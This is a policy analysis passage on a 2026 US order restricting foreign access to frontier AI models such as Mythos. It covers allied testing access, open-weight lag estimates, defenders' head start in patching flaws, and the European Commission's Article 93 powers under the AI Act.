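Geist (2026), in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, doubts that the strategy is enough, because Canada can't outspend the American companies and many organisations can't rely on open models alone. He wants Canada to use its trade talks with the United States to get a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones. If that fails, he wants Canada to get priority over other allies. Priority might help Canada, but it would leave every other ally further back in the queue.

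Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to an August Financial Times report cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. None of these governments is publicly known to have changed its procurement rules because of the order.

### Who abroad has the restricted models now?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release. Some British officials suspected that the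 White House had asked Anthropic to hold it back, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the United States and abroad as quickly as possible.

There is better evidence of a request later that month. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American testers had examined them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which fits the official's account only if American testers had gone first or the policy had exceptions.

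The White House had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name the others. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

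| Foreign body | Before the order | Since the order | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards | Tested GPT-6 Astra before release; did not have Mythos 5.1 at launch; testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| ENISA | EU in talks with Anthropic | Testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September | Testing; further conditions not reported |
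| Japan's government and several banks | Had Mythos Preview from 2 June; major banks also had GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not reported | Defensive use through Anthropic's partner programme |
| Canada's cyber defence agency | Had access as a trusted partner | Not reported | Defensive use through the same programme |
| Other Glasswing members abroad | Offered access in more than 15 countries | Still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June; did not have Mythos 5.1 at launch | Since October, the most specialised tier also requires US government vetting |

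Little is known about when each Glasswing member abroad regained access. NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* listed the European Commission among the international users of Mythos 5 in early July, which seems to conflict with ENISA's wait until September. American agencies have had easier access. Around the start of December, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud service for American government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

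Informal requests have mattered to allied governments for longer than the export order, which lasted 18 days. They are also harder to plan around, because a request needs no published reason or end date. The August framework for reviewing models may also restrict sharing with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the questions that outsiders cannot settle while the framework's text is unpublished.

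### Does an order keep the capability from adversaries?

An adversary who loses access to one American model can try another, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June. Even an order covering every American developer would lose much of its effect once someone published the weights of an equally capable model.

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the estimate held for that model, an open-weight model with equal cyber ability would have appeared between early August and early November. About two months of that lead had passed by 12 June, so an order could have protected the remaining two to five months.

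That calculation could easily be wrong, because AISI's estimate was not a prediction about the latest jumps at the frontier, and Mythos Preview may have been one. Kimi K3 reportedly came close to matching Fable 5 in July, which would imply a lag of weeks, but CNBC was judging general ability, not hacking. Peter Haigh, a British cyber official, forecast that open models would become as skilled as GPT-6 Astra during 2027, which is compatible with a lag of four months or well over a year.

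The estimate also measures how long the public has to wait, and a hostile government may not have to wait as long. A foreign intelligence agency might have an unreleased model of its own, steal an American one or buy access through a front company. An ordinary criminal might have to wait longer, because running the largest models takes expensive hardware. Solicitors Journal describes this cost as an obstacle for attackers, but adds that open models often need much less computing power than closed ones of similar ability.

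The best argument that an order can work is that it could slow copying. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that officials who suspected Chinese access to Mythos reportedly feared distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, though only one source said so. If foreign developers keep up partly by distilling American models, cutting off their access could put them further behind, but nobody has published an estimate of how far. Anthropic already barred users in China, so the order's extra effect would have come from blocking people who evaded that ban, and a narrower rule could have targeted them.

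### Time for defenders or customers for rivals

A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it, and there is fairly good evidence that they can find flaws quickly. Glasswing partners reported 129,000 flaws. According to unwire.hk, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, with 138 code repositories between them, in 12 days. Similar reviews had previously taken a larger team several months.

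Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. Suppose a maintainer takes a month to write a patch and an organisation takes three months to install it, which would be faster than many of the providers in ENISA's survey. If an open model of equal skill arrives four months after defenders get access to the restricted one, a flaw they find on the first day is fixed just in time. If it arrives after seven months, they can search for three months and still have the fixes installed in time. No public study compares organisations that had Mythos with similar ones that did not, or shows how many attacks the head start prevented.

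The argument for giving defenders a model before the public gets it is a weaker argument for excluding foreigners. When an American company finds a flaw in Firefox, the patch protects users in Japan too. But only someone with access to a Japanese bank's private code can search it for flaws, so an order that excludes the bank gives its attackers time to catch up.

Opponents argue that orders like this drive customers elsewhere, which weakens American companies and American influence. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 June that Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had launched models within weeks of the order and presented them as alternatives to Mythos and Fable. The launches show that rivals saw a commercial opportunity, but not that customers switched or that the products were as good. The companies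 had probably been developing the models since before the order.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, said the administration was torn between spreading American AI and holding back the strongest models, according to NDTV. He favours spreading it and admitted that his side was losing.

Solicitors Journal compares the order with the US controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed once strong encryption was freely available everywhere and then mainly hurt American companies. Anyone could download encryption software as good as the American product, whereas a user who leaves Anthropic for an open model may still have to accept being months behind. The comparison will fit better if that lag shrinks.

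Allied governments' actions in 2026 suggest that this gap still mattered to them. The EU negotiated for five months to test American models, and Britain fought to keep its access. Switching has other drawbacks. Geist calls reliance on Chinese AI a "non-starter" for Canada. Cynthia Lee of the security company Delinea said in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Asian companies selling to the United States might face more scrutiny over whether their products use non-American models. So far there is more evidence of governments wanting a second supplier than of customers leaving the first. That could change slowly, as contracts expire and domestic models improve.

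### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The EU can also cut off access to a model, but only in its own market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 93 it may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

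The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself or through independent experts. A panel of scientists can alert it to a suspected danger. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. If Amazon had reported its jailbreak to the Commission, Anthropic could have offered to train a new classifier by an agreed date.

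The AI Act also gives developers procedural rights borrowed from EU product-safety law. The Commission has to state its exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no comparable rights.

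A developer usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding measure. The measure stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it, so a European appeal might also come too late to save a product launch. The parties might first dispute whether an Article 93 request is binding enough to challenge, though the threat of a fine suggests that it is. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

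The European Commission's power to restrict a model under the AI Act depends on the model's risks in Europe, regardless of its users' nationality. A restriction would cover both French and American customers in Paris, and neither their governments nor the developer's would choose the exceptions. But the Act does not let the Commission force an American company to supply a model that the US government wants it to withhold.
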